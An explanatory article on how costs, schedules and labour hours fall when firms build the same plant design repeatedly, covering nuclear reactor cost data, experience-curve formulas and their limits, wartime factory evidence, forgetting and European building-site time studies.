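# Standardized plant designs and learning from repeat builds

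## What it means to build the same plant again

Companies and governments that need many factories or power stations often settle on one design and build it repeatedly. Chip makers and car makers do this, and so did France when it built most of its nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. A repeat build is a plant with substantially the same design as one its builder has already completed or begun. The builder usually expects it to cost less, go up faster and reach full production sooner than the one before.

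When a firm builds the same plant ten times, how much faster it builds the tenth than the first depends largely on what the first plant's time and money went into. Some of the first plant's tasks never come up again. Others come up every time and go faster with practice, and a few take as long on the tenth plant as on the first.

### The stages of a project

The most detailed accounts come from nuclear power, because the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, regularly publishes cost figures for plants in those countries. Reactors are an extreme case because they need far more paperwork and testing than a car plant. The order of the stages carries over to other industries, but their proportions do not.

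Before building a plant, engineers fix the layout, specify each pump and cable run, write the test procedures and assemble the safety case for the regulator. For a new reactor this takes several million hours of work, according to NEA's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020). A repeat build needs only a small part of that work. The owner starts from a reference design, a complete plant design prepared for reuse, and changes what depends on the site. This includes the ground conditions, the cooling-water works and any facilities shared with neighbouring units (NEA, 2019; first published in 2000). Engineers must also update the design to meet new laws and replace equipment that suppliers no longer sell, so a plant built years after the original will match it less closely.

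Repeating a design reduces the work of approving it as well as the work of drawing it. British inspectors spent some 350 person-years assessing the safety of Sizewell B, the country's first pressurised water reactor, and expected to need only 35 to 70 for a close copy next door. They expected inspecting the copy's construction, testing and commissioning to take about as much work as before. Nobody built the copy, so both estimates are forecasts, though they came from the people who would have done the work.

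Site work comes next: clearing and levelling, foundations, roads, water and a grid connection. Practice helps less here because the ground is different each time, and the cost model in NEA's older study assigns every new site the same amount for its own engineering and facilities. A second unit on the same site uses the roads and water intakes built for the first, and building several units together saves about 15% of capital cost. Locatelli (2018), in *Why Are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, calls this a co-siting economy and distinguishes it from learning. A firm that builds its ten plants on ten sites loses most of this saving, however much experience it gains.

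Crews can get faster at building the structure and installing equipment. Civil works account for about half of a reactor's direct labour, according to NEA's 2020 breakdown. At Laguna Verde in Mexico, where a utility built two identical reactors four years apart, the second half of construction took six years on the first unit and four and a half on the second. Some of this kind of gain has little to do with the crews' skill. On a first plant, the drawings are often still changing while people pour concrete. When construction of the Flamanville 3 reactor in France began in 2007, engineers had finished only about 40% of the detailed design, and many changes followed during construction. A copy built from finished drawings avoids the need to tear out and redo work because of such changes.

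Commissioning is the testing and start-up of installed systems before normal operation. At Laguna Verde it fell from about 17 months for the first reactor to 7 for the second, the largest proportional saving at any stage in the Mexican figures. This is somewhat at odds with the British inspectors' forecast of no saving. The second reactor probably needs as many checks but has fewer faults, though one pair of reactors is too little evidence to be sure.

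The last stage is ramp-up, the period between first production and full output at normal yield, where yield is the share of output that is good enough to sell. In a chip or battery factory, ramp-up can decide whether the project makes money, because much of the product is scrapped until engineers find the right settings. A copy can start with the settings that worked last time. This is the idea behind copy-exact, Intel's rule that engineers reproduce everything that might affect the process unless a review approves a change.

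### Where the gains come from

These savings come from reusing drawings and approvals, from suppliers making the same parts again, from crews and managers repeating their work, and from having already solved start-up faults. In practice these sources overlap, but their savings differ in size and in how long they last.

The savings from reusing the paperwork come all at once. Korean figures in NEA's older study compare the overnight cost (construction cost without interest) of a first and second pair of standard reactors. The total fell from 1,150 to 981 thousand won per kilowatt, or about 15%. Design and management services fell from 169 to 58 thousand won per kilowatt, which accounts for about two-thirds of the saving.

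Suppliers save money by spreading the cost of tooling, drawings and qualification tests over more pieces, and their workers get faster too. NEA's 2020 guide links these savings to guaranteed orders for a series of identical components, which let a supplier plan its people and machines around the work. In the Korean case, equipment and materials made up more than half of the cost but fell by only 5%. Part of the reason may be that suppliers already have experience making much of what goes into a new plant. At Sizewell B, the extra cost of being first came to 42% of the software bill but only 1.5% of the turbine bill, because the turbine maker was already producing an established machine.

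Crews and managers improve by repeating the same job, so the next plant has to start before they disperse but after they have learned something to pass on. Bolisetti, Abou-Jaoude and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Capital Cost Reduction Pathways for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, assume that each plant overlaps the next by 75% and expect this to be nearly optimal for learning. On that schedule, the second plant is three-quarters built when the first is finished, so faults that appear only when the first is commissioned are discovered too late to change how most of the second is built.

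Experience with start-up faults helps a repeat build only once someone has solved them. NLR, a US government laboratory, publishes yearly cost baselines for energy technologies. In its conservative case for reactors, many of the first unit's problems are still unsolved when the next one is built. In that case, the second plant uses the same drawings, but its execution is close to a first attempt.

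Bolisetti and colleagues also estimated the size of each contribution. In one scenario, the overnight cost of the thirteenth reactor falls to about a quarter of what the first would have cost without a firm series of orders. Avoided rework accounts for 30 percentage points of that fall, experience and standardization across sites for 23, higher labour productivity for 13, bulk orders for 5 and a smoother supply chain for 4. These figures come from a spreadsheet, and some of its inputs are judgements, such as a score from 0 to 2 for the contractor's proficiency. The first plant in the scenario also goes badly, so a large part of what looks like learning is recovery from a poor start. A firm that builds its first plant well has less to gain from the second.

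### Standardization and learning

A copied plant can therefore be cheaper from the second unit onward even without further improvement. The cost model in NEA's older study assigns all the one-off costs to the first unit and includes a programme effect, which is the spreading of those costs over later units. It treats gains from practice separately, as a productivity effect that begins only with the third unit. A French study by the utility EDF and the reactor builder Framatome put the one-off extra cost at 15% to 55%, depending on how much of the design was new.

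At the top of that range, with each plant on its own site, the first plant costs 155 if an ordinary copy costs 100. The second plant costs 100, only because the firm no longer has to pay for the design. With the productivity gain that the French calculations assumed, the eighth plant costs about 90. Of the total fall of 65, then, 55 comes from not paying for the design again and 10 comes from practice over the following six plants.

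The industry calls the first plant built to a design first-of-a-kind (FOAK). An nth-of-a-kind plant is a later one, built after the firm has solved most of the start-up problems. How much later is a matter of convention. *Why FOAK Nuclear Reactors are So Expensive*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, puts it at roughly the fifth reactor. NEA's 2020 guide counts some reactors as first-of-a-kind even though others of their design already existed, because nobody had arranged to pass on the lessons from the earlier builds.

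Learning proper has its own measure. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost, labour or time falls with each doubling of the number of units built. At a learning rate of 20%, if the first plant costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The tenth costs about 48. Each further saving of a fifth takes twice as many plants as the one before, so the early copies bring most of the benefit. (The formula for the plants in between, and the point at which real projects stop following it, are a subject of their own.)

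This curve is misleading when fitted to a series that is mostly programme effect. In the French example, the cost drops from 155 to 100 between the first plant and the second, which looks like a learning rate of 35%. At that rate the eighth plant should cost about 42, but it costs 90 in the model that produced the numbers.

The better estimates separate the first-of-a-kind premium from the learning rate. Idaho National Laboratory's *Literature Review of Adv Reactor Cost Estimates* (2024) lists a premium of 1.3 to 2.1 times and a learning rate of 5% to 15%. Excluding the premium, the tenth plant in a series would cost about 84% as much as the first at a 5% learning rate, and about 58% as much at a 15% rate. These figures cover only cost.

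Learning can also conflict with copying. INL's *Advanced Fuel Cycle Cost Basis Report* defines learning as the experience that comes with each new build and includes design improvements among its results, along with greater efficiency and fewer mistakes. A firm that improves the design each time is learning, but it is no longer building quite the same plant, and it may have to pay for some of the drawings and approvals again.

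### Time, hours, money and yield

Most of the figures so far have been about cost, but the question about the tenth plant was how much sooner it is finished. Cost and construction duration do not fall at the same rate. Construction duration runs from the start of main construction (for reactors, the first concrete) to commercial operation. Between the two Korean pairs it fell from 75 months to 53, or 29%, while overnight cost fell by half that percentage.

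Locatelli reports that at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, which has four units of one design, the fourth unit cost some 20–25% less than the first but was built on the same schedule. The owner wanted one new unit a year and had no use for a faster one. A study of Barakah's construction times would therefore find no learning, even though its costs suggest a good deal. The size of the saving is uncertain, since NEA's 2020 guide cites a fall of more than 50% for the same four units. Locatelli prefers to compare construction times because costs must first be adjusted for inflation, financing terms and exchange rates. But construction times can also mislead, because an owner can choose the schedule, as happened at Barakah.

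Longer construction also adds interest, which the overnight cost excludes by definition. For a reactor with an overnight cost of $4,500 per kilowatt and capital at 7%, NEA's 2020 guide calculates that interest makes up 32% of the total investment if construction takes ten years and 19% if it takes five. Halving the construction time therefore cuts the total investment by about a sixth, even though the overnight cost stays the same.

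Saving labour hours does not necessarily shorten a project. A crew that needs a fifth fewer hours may finish a fifth sooner, or the contractor may send fewer people and finish on the same day. The crew may also be working on something that was not holding up the project. The guide puts labour of all kinds, including engineers, at about 61% of a reactor's main construction contract, so cutting all those hours by a fifth at the same wages would lower the contract price by about 12%. Other costs need not fall at the same rate. Bolisetti and colleagues describe earlier models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that use separate learning rates of 7% for materials, 13% for site labour and 16% for factory work. By the tenth plant, these rates would leave materials at 79% of their first cost, site labour at 63% and factory work at 56%. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of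 the three, and a rate measured in a factory does not apply to site work.

Yield is the measure least tied to construction speed. A firm can build a factory in record time and then produce scrap for a year, or build slowly and have saleable output in the first week. Whether the tenth plant is "finished sooner" depends on whether "finished" means the end of construction or the start of full output.

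The evidence on repeat building divides along the same lines. Time studies on building sites show how fast a crew speeds up at a task, but not whether the building opened earlier. Company records, of which Intel's are the best known, cover ramp-up and yield, but the company decides what to publish. Studies of firms with several plants can test whether experience passes from one site to another. Statistics on fleets of reactors and coal units cover many whole projects, but they mix the effects of repetition with those of changes in size, regulation and wages. Plants copied abroad show what happens when a different workforce builds the same design. Data-centre and factory programmes now under way show current building speeds, though the figures often come from the companies that build them.

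## The mathematics of experience curves and where they flatten

A learning rate gives the cost of the second, fourth and eighth plants. The formula for the plants in between comes from T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 he published graphs of the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts that the lines looked straight on logarithmic scales. A straight line on those scales is a power law:

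y = a·x⁻ᵏ

In the experience curve y = ax⁻ᵏ, x is the number of units built so far, y is the labour, cost or time per unit, a is the value for the first unit, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. Doubling x multiplies y by 2⁻ᵏ, so the learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Wright's labour figures gave k = 0.322, so each doubling cut labour per unit to 80% of its previous level (an 80% curve). A 90% curve has a k of about 0.15. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that Wright also found a much flatter 95% curve for raw materials, so the 80% that people usually quote from him applies only to labour.

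Writers define y in two ways, which causes some confusion. In Wright's paper it was the average over all the units built so far, as Gottlieb and Haugbølle (2010) explain in *The repetition effect in building and construction works*, a review for Denmark's railway planners. Many later writers use the same formula for the latest unit alone. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies Wright's formula to future fusion plants, still defines y as the average. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80 on an 80% curve for the latest unit, but 60 on an 80% curve for the average, because 100 and 60 average 80.

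A running average can also hide the end of learning, because it keeps falling after unit times have levelled off. Suppose the first unit takes 100 hours and every later one takes 50. The average is 75 hours after two units, 55 after ten and 50.5 after a hundred. Gottlieb and Haugbølle list two construction studies in which figures for single units predicted later performance better than running averages did.

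### Why the savings run out

A firm doubles its total number of plants three times between its first plant and its eighth, and another three times between its 128th and its 1,024th. If the first plant costs 100 and the learning rate is 20%, the first three doublings cut the cost per plant from 100 to 51 over seven builds. The later three cut it from 21 to 11 over 896 builds. A firm that builds one plant a year takes seven years to reach its eighth plant and another 56 to complete the next three doublings, at its 64th.

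If costs follow a power law with exponent k, the percentage saving on each extra plant is roughly k divided by the number already built. On an 80% curve, the eleventh plant is about 3% cheaper than the tenth, and the 101st is about 0.3% cheaper than the hundredth. Ordinary variation between sites would hide a difference as small as 0.3%, so costs can appear to have reached a plateau even when the power law has no floor.

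Logarithmic charts make the flattening of an experience curve easy to miss. *Profit from the learning curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) plots an 80% curve on both kinds of axes. On ordinary axes it drops quickly and then trails off, while on logarithmic axes it is a straight line that is easy to extend with a ruler. The Boston Consulting Group, which sold advice based on the experience curve, told clients in 1968 that the decline in costs "goes on in time without limit". The formula allows this, since unit cost approaches zero as cumulative output grows, but real work has steps that practice cannot remove, such as waiting for concrete to harden.

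### Formulas with a head start or a floor

Engineers have altered Wright's formula to allow for earlier experience, for work that cannot go faster, or for both.

| Form | Formula | Earlier experience | Work that practice cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | y = a·x⁻ᵏ | none | none |
| Plateau | y = a·x⁻ᵏ up to unit p, then constant | none | whatever is left at unit p |
| Stanford-B | y = a·(x + B)⁻ᵏ | worth B units | none |
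| DeJong | y = a·[M + (1 − M)·x⁻ᵏ] | none | a share M of the first unit |
| S-curve | y = a·[M + (1 − M)·(x + B)⁻ᵏ] | worth B units | a share M of the first unit |
| Exponential | y = c + (a − c)·e^(−g(x − 1)) | already reflected in a | a fixed amount c |

In the Stanford-B form, B is the crew's prior experience, measured in units and usually between 0 and 10, and a is what a crew with no experience would need for the first unit. M in DeJong's formula is the incompressible share. It is 0 for purely manual work and 1 for fully automatic work, and Gottlieb and Haugbølle use 0.5 for manual work that depends on equipment such as a crane. The S-curve combines the two corrections. Learning slows gradually in DeJong's formula but stops abruptly at some unit p in the plateau form.

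In the exponential form, each new unit removes the same fraction of the remaining gap above the floor c. If the gap halves between the first unit and the third, it halves again by the fifth and again by the seventh. Under a power law, each equal proportional saving takes more units than the last. An exponential curve is therefore nearly flat after a modest number of units.

Gottlieb and Haugbølle's worked example shows how much the choice of formula matters. A contractor puts up 1,200 identical sets of masts for the overhead wires along 60 kilometres of railway. The first set takes 50 hours, and the work follows a 90% curve, which is about the average they found for repetitive building work. Under Wright's formula, the average time per set falls to 35 hours after ten sets and about 17 after all 1,200, for a total of 20,714 hours. Under DeJong's formula, if half the work cannot be sped up,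 the average is 43 hours after ten sets and about 34 at the end, for a total of 40,357 hours. A planner who wrongly assumed that all the work could speed up would therefore hire about half the labour needed.

In the same example, dividing the work among crews that learn separately increases the total hours. If two crews put up 600 sets each, Wright's formula gives a total of 22,984 hours, 11% more than a single crew needs. With ten crews, the total is about 41% more than with one. A firm building many plants at once faces this problem unless its crews share what they learn.

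### Why early plants do not reveal the floor

Prior experience saves the most time on the first units, and its effect fades as more are built. If the mast crew begins with experience worth ten units, the Stanford-B formula gives about 35 hours for the first set instead of 50. After 1,200 sets, its average is practically the same as that of Wright's formula.

An incompressible share shows up late. Take a firm whose second plant costs 10% less than its first. Perhaps everything is improving on a 90% curve, or perhaps half the work is fixed and the other half is improving on an 80% curve. For the cost of the latest plant, these two cases give the following:

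| Plants built | All work on a 90% curve | Half fixed, half on an 80% curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 81 | 82 |
| 8 | 73 | 76 |
| 1,024 | 35 | 55 |
| about 1 million | 12 | 51 |

Slow improvement in all the work and fast improvement in half of it save nearly the same amount at first. After eight plants the two cases differ by three percentage points, a gap that bad weather or one late delivery could easily explain. After a million plants their costs differ fourfold. The difference becomes clear only when the fast-improving half has little room left to improve, and few firms have built enough copies of a plant to reach that point.

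A more elaborate curve does not solve the problem. In a study of 60 construction operations quoted by Gottlieb and Haugbølle, Everett and Farghal found that cubic curves matched completed work best but predicted future work poorly. Wright's straight line was the most reliable predictor. This is a good reason to use Wright's formula for the next few units, but weak support for using it a thousand units out. A better way to estimate M is probably to go through the project step by step and identify the steps that have a minimum duration.

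Theory also suggests a ceiling. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, describe a manager who must choose a setting such as the speed of a production line. The best setting varies from run to run around an average that the manager does not know at the start. Each run gives the manager more information about that average. Expected efficiency is A·(1 − v − w)ᴺ, where A is efficiency with perfect settings, v is the manager's remaining uncertainty about the average, w is the variation from run to run and N is the number of separate tasks. Practice shrinks v towards zero but does not change w, so efficiency levels off at A·(1 − w)ᴺ. Improvement is slower when N is large, because the effects of mistakes in different tasks multiply.

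They fitted versions of this model to twelve sets of data. At a steel-finishing plant, productivity eventually rose 2.9-fold, and half of the gain came in the first eight months. At a munitions factory, workers' productivity rose much less, and most of the gain came within weeks. The model matches the steel data only loosely, but in both places learning on one fixed process eventually stopped.

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the shape of the curve from how common each problem is. The share of problems still unsolved falls exponentially if all are equally common, and follows a power law if a few are common and a great many are rare. Building plants is probably closer to the second case. A firm meets the common faults in its first two or three plants, while a fault that affects one site in fifty may first appear on the fortieth. That would give large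 early gains followed by a long run of small ones. Novikov also shows that quite different mechanisms produce curves of identical shape, so a good fit does not show which mechanism is at work.

The parts of a plant also improve at different speeds, which flattens the total cost curve even when each part follows its own power law. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, give the example of an electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water. One component, with a learning rate of 18%, made up 51% of the initial cost. Its share would fall to 24% after manufacturers had built a thousand times as many cells. As the fast-improving parts become a smaller share of the cost, improving them further saves less.

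Machine-paced production has its own kind of plateau, which Nicholas Baloff studied in the 1960s. Mishina's account of Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows how it arises. Ford built the knowledge of how to make the aircraft into permanent steel dies, special machine tools and a moving line. The plant took very long to start working properly, and the war ended before it reached peak capacity. Mishina argues that such a plant improves only until it reaches the output its designers intended, and that the apparent learning is a period of adjustment. If so, the mechanized parts of a repeat build gain little from practice once the equipment works.

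Still, improvement can resume after a plateau. In an 1899 study that Jovanovic and Nyarko cite, trainee telegraph operators stopped improving at receiving messages after sixteen weeks. They started improving again in the twenty-fourth week, and their productivity doubled over the next sixteen weeks. A builder whose fourth, fifth and sixth plants take equally long may have reached a floor, or may be about to improve by changing its method.

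### Is it experience that lowers the cost?

All of these formulas put cumulative output on the horizontal axis. In most industries, calendar time, factory size, investment and research rise along with it, and input prices shift as well. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the falling cost curve is one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but not that researchers have shown organizational learning to be its cause. He counts only one of Wright's three explanations as clearly about learning. The other two would also fit ordinary economies of scale, in which a larger factory has lower unit costs from the day it opens.

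Cause can also run backwards, since lower prices bring more orders. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) explain the difficulty in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose cost falls by a rate s each year whatever anyone builds, and also falls with experience at a true exponent k. Demand grows by a rate d each year and rises by E percent for each percent that the price falls. Someone who fits Wright's formula to the resulting data will not find k. The fitted exponent will be

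(s + k·d) / (s·E + d)

An experience curve can show learning where there is none. Suppose costs and prices fall 2% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, and demand would grow 5% a year at constant prices. If each 1% fall in price also raises demand by 1%, output grows about 7% a year. The fitted exponent is then 0.02/0.07, or about 0.29, which corresponds to a learning rate of 18%, close to Wright's figure for aeroplanes. Power stations could also show learning that did not occur if utilities order more of the designs that are going well and cancel the ones that are not.

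In the 78 years of milk data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), cost fell by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year. Attributing the whole fall to experience gives an exponent of 2.6, which means that each doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost by 83%. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, Nordhaus thinks that estimates of this kind are generally too high and that realistic exponents lie between 0 and 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of at most 29%.

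The largest test of Wright's law as a forecasting tool covers 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted several formulas to each technology's data up to some past year and checked the forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, narrowly ahead of a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. They attribute the small gap to production, which grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls by 2% a year and cumulative output grows by 10% a year, cost follows a power law of cumulative output with an exponent of about 0.2, even if output has no effect on cost. A formula that combined experience and time fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

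These results cover yearly prices or costs per unit of a product, though people often cite them in support of experience curves in general. Prices include profit margins and the cost of materials, and the data don't measure how long a factory or power station takes to build. Most of the products are also made in far larger numbers than plants. The results are therefore a reason to expect the cost of solar panels or transistors to keep falling for a while, but they give little guidance on whether the tenth copy of a plant will open sooner than the fifth.

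### Evidence from wartime factories

The effects of experience and time on costs are easier to separate in data from the Second World War than in peacetime data, because the armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and orders rose and then collapsed. Lafond and colleagues assembled 152 monthly series of labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and ten indices of contract prices. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that would have happened anyway, though the split varies considerably between products. On average, a curve that attributes the whole fall to experience overstates its effect by about a factor of two.

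Mishina studied one of the best-known cases in detail, the B-17 bomber that Boeing built at its Plant No. 2 in Seattle. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Wright's formula fits the monthly figures with a learning rate of 27.9% and accounts for about 92% of the variation. But the errors follow a pattern, especially in 1944, when Boeing was cutting production. By December an airframe took 21,357 hours, although the formula predicted that hours would keep falling because cumulative output was still rising.

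Mishina then looked inside the plant and found that the organization of the work had improved. Parts fitted without rework, and managers divided the airframe into more sections so that more people could work on it at once. An airframe spent about a month and a half in the plant in late 1942 and half a month in 1944. Boeing had equipped the plant for 75 aircraft a month, and it delivered 362 at its peak. Equipment does not explain the gains, because nearly all of it was in place by the end of 1942. Workers' skill does not explain them either, since experienced men left for the armed forces and Boeing replaced them with people who had never worked in a factory. Design changes mostly added guns and made the aircraft harder to build.

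Mishina replaced cumulative output with the highest monthly output the plant had reached. This measure fit the data better, and once it was in the equation, cumulative output had no detectable effect. He concludes that the plant learned by having to produce at rates it had not reached before. If that holds for plant construction, a firm will keep improving only while it keeps raising its pace, and one that builds a steady one plant a year will stop improving quite early.

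Mishina's result may not hold generally. Boeing was preparing to build a different bomber during the cutback, and Mishina grants that the confusion could have hidden some learning. Lafond and colleagues say that his result does not carry over to their wider data. For example, monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours per car kept falling. In Mishina's favour, Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, found only two studies that compared cumulative output, calendar time and maximum output, and maximum output did best in both. One was Mishina's and the other was of a tyre-cord factory. The wartime series are much broader evidence, so it seems safer to assume that repetition helps even at a steady pace, though by less than a simple curve suggests.

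### Forgetting

Wright's formula also treats experience as permanent, so the hundredth aeroplane benefits as much from the first as from the ninety-ninth. A simple way to include forgetting is to multiply the old total by a retention factor r each period before adding the new units. With r = 1, the result is Wright's x.

Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated r for the Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during World War II. In Mishina's summary, a yard retained only 3.2% of its knowledge after a year, or about 75% from one month to the next. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, also finds that the data fit a model in which experience fades, but not a simple learning model. Mishina doubts that anyone forgets as fast as the shipyard figure implies, and notes that the data combine many independent yards.

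Even slow forgetting produces a plateau, because at a constant building rate the stock of experience stops growing once each period's losses equal the new units. A yard that launches ten ships a month and keeps 75% of its experience each month never has more than about 40 ships' worth, however long it keeps building. A firm that builds one plant a year and keeps 90% of its experience each year levels off at ten plants' worth. On an 80% curve, its costs would settle at about 48% of the first plant's. If the firm then stopped building for ten years, it would have about a third of its experience left.

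## What time studies on building sites found

Much of the evidence so far on learning and forgetting comes from factories and shipyards, where workers return to the same place every day. Building crews move from site to site, work mostly outdoors and leave when their part is done. In the 1950s and 1960s, European researchers timed such crews to see whether they still got faster with repetition. Most did, but by less than the aircraft workers in Wright's figures.

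### The United Nations study

The largest collection of these timings is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Effect of Repetition on Building Operations and Processes on Site* (1965). Europe was short of housing and building workers, and governments wanted to know how much labour they would save by ordering identical buildings in long series. Twelve countries, including Poland, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, sent in existing results. They had recorded hours in different ways, so the commission warned against comparing their results closely.

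At well-organized sites, labour time fell by 8% to 13% with each doubling of the number of units. Repetitive building work generally showed falls of 7% to 13%, compared with 20% on Wright's curve. In one of the most detailed studies, a Swedish contractor made about 30,000 observations of nearly 100 operations on 44 one-family houses. Total hours per house, including delays from bad weather, fell by 10% with each doubling, and by 8% at another of the contractor's projects.

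In some of the series, the last units took far less labour than the first:

| Repeated work | Country | Units | Labour at the start | Labour at the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeys in five identical four-storey blocks | Finland | 20 | 1,980 hours | 480 hours | 76% |
| Storeys in three identical six-storey blocks | Finland | 18 | 1,800 hours | 650 hours | 64% |
| Flats in three-storey blocks | Netherlands | 240 | 1,990 hours | 732 hours | 63% |
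| Setting up room-sized steel moulds for concrete | France | 553 | 2.8 days | 0.79 days | 72% |

These falls look too large for a 90% curve, partly because the curves describe running averages. The 240 Dutch flats took an average of 882 hours each. Each time the number of flats built doubled, that average fell by about 10%, while the hours for the latest flat fell by about 12%. The Finnish blocks improved much faster than this and are probably among the best cases.

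### Which tasks improve, and for how long

The Institute for Building Research in Hanover, West Germany, timed crews casting concrete floors. Building the formwork (the moulds that hold wet concrete) took 1.40 hours per square metre the first time and 1.04 the second. The time fell by another 13% and 11% in the next two rounds. Pouring the concrete took about the same time for eight rounds, because it depended on the output of a machine. The contractor then reorganized the mixing, and the hours fell by about 40%.

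Bricklayers in the same German study hardly improved, since they had learned their trade long before. Jarkas (2016), in *Learning effect on labour productivity of repetitive concrete masonry blockwork*, also found little sign that the hours for laying concrete blocks fell from floor to floor in 52 multi-storey residential buildings.

Crews improved most when the method was new to them. On a group of French towers, putting up prefabricated wall panels took about 125% longer on the first floor than on the sixth, compared with 30% to 40% longer for formwork and concreting. But a large improvement can simply reflect a slow start. When British researchers compared brick houses with houses of a newer type on the same site, the hours for the newer type fell more sharply but never below those for brick.

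Finishing work seems to benefit less from repetition than structural work. When builders in Israel put up two identical four-storey blocks one after the other, the second took 83% of the first one's hours for the structure but 98% for the finishing.

Crews also differed widely in how long they kept getting faster. The French crew with the steel moulds reached a steady speed after about 100 rounds, and the crews on the French towers did so by about the sixth storey. Norwegian workers were still getting faster after handling 22,000 bolts. An expert who reviewed Gottlieb and Haugbølle's report wrote that improvement in specific tasks such as formwork often stops after about ten repetitions.

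### Larger samples and a sceptic

The largest single set of measurements comes from Denmark, in a 1973 study by Lichtenberg and Schiøtz that Gottlieb and Haugbølle summarize. It analysed about 1,000 data sets on some 50 operations at about 20 sites, mostly concrete work with some earthworks and sewers. Wright's formula fitted most of the data reasonably well, with an average curve of 84%. Individual results ranged from 76% to about 93%, and Lichtenberg and Schiøtz could not explain some of the deviations from the pattern.

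The Danish average implies faster learning than the United Nations figures. Some commentators partly credit Danish managers, who leave more decisions to the crews. The mix of tasks may also matter, because the Danish sample is mostly structural work and includes little of the finishing work that barely improved in Israel.

The learning curves in the Danish review's studies range from 68% to 100%, or savings of 32% to zero per doubling. Gottlieb and Haugbølle chose 6% to 12% for their own budget estimates. *Modeling and Simulating Learning Development in Construction* (1992) recommends treating learning as partly random when simulating a project, because many chance factors affect learning on a site.

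Forecasts based on a few repetitions are also unreliable. Everett and Farghal, whose data from 60 field operations favoured Wright's formula as a predictor, later found that forecasts become accurate once a crew has finished 25% to 30% of the work. A contractor building 200 identical flats would reach that point after 50 to 60 flats. A firm planning eight plants would reach it after two or three, which is too few points to fit a trend line with much confidence.

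A 2007 agreement between Danish employers and unions accounts for the learning effect in piecework pay. A crew that completes no more than 15% of the planned number of pieces receives 40% more time for each one, because it has had less chance to get faster.

The main sceptic is H. Randolph Thomas, a professor of civil engineering at Pennsylvania State University. Contractors often use learning curves to claim damages when a client disrupts their work, but Thomas thinks most of these curves do not show learning (*Construction Learning Curves*, 2009). He says learning needs a fairly complex task, identical units and a stable working environment, and that most projects lack at least one of these. Using 14 curves from real projects, he argues that the early units usually took longer because something went wrong at the start, so a steep curve can be a sign of bad management.

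The United Nations material gives Thomas some support. On Finnish sites, hours often fell faster at the start than Wright's formula predicts, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe mostly blamed poor planning before work began. But recovery from a bad start does not explain why workers were still getting faster after thousands of bolts.

If Thomas is right, a company that repeats a plant design should expect one large saving on the second build and little after that, which is the pattern a first-of-a-kind premium produces.

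### Interruptions

Even when crews learn, they lose some of their speed quite easily. In his essay *Where are my damn learning curves?*, Brian Potter, who studies construction at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes two multi-storey concrete buildings on which the crews had been getting steadily faster. Work on one stopped for a year because the contractor ran into financial trouble, and work on the other stopped for a week at Easter. In both cases, productivity was clearly lower when the crews came back.

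A case in the report of the UN Economic Commission for Europe suggests that forgetting is only part of the reason crews lose so much speed after a week's break. Swedish workers who were facing the outside walls of houses had to stop twice. They forgot many of the measurements they had known by heart, and other crews disturbed the arrangement of the workplace during the breaks. According to calculations in the Swedish study, a later break causes a greater loss of time, since a practised crew has more speed to lose.

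Replacing a crew has a similar effect. When the roofing crew on the Swedish houses changed between the fourth and fifth houses, the contractor lost about 47 hours of labour. The commission doubted that the contractor could have saved that much by using the first crew elsewhere. It also reasoned that a new crew should not have to start from nothing, because the tools, materials and working method are already in place.

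A change of design can slow a crew even when there is no break in the work. A Dutch contractor built 230 houses in three sizes, starting with 126 of the smallest. The crews went straight from the last house of one size to the first of the next, often within ten minutes, but still needed a long time to get used to the new dimensions. The differences in size alone added about 1,000 florins to the labour cost of each house.

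Weather interrupts outdoor work too. The French crews using steel moulds set up fewer per day in December, January and March than in the months before and after. According to the commission, seasonal effects in Finland sometimes hid every other influence on productivity.

A factory avoids most of these problems because it has a roof, a fixed layout and a workforce that makes the same product week after week. On a building site, the contractor has to arrange such continuity deliberately, and the commission concluded that managers grossly underestimated its value.

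### Does experience survive from one project to the next?

Potter uses these interruptions to explain why houses have not become cheaper to build. The United States had about 45 million homes in 1950 and has built more than 100 million since. On a 90% learning curve, that should have cut the cost by about a sixth. But Potter (2025) reports in *Labor Productivity in Construction* that 100 square feet of house took about 85 hours of labour in 1962 and takes about 86.5 hours by modern estimates. He argues that crews learn within a project, but the industry loses that learning when the project ends because the next one has a new team, owner, layout and site.

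The national figures are weak evidence for this. A saving of a sixth over seven decades is small, and Potter points out that houses now have more bathrooms, better insulation and stronger frames to withstand wind and earthquakes. The extra work could have cancelled out a modest gain from experience, in which case the hours per square foot would not show it.

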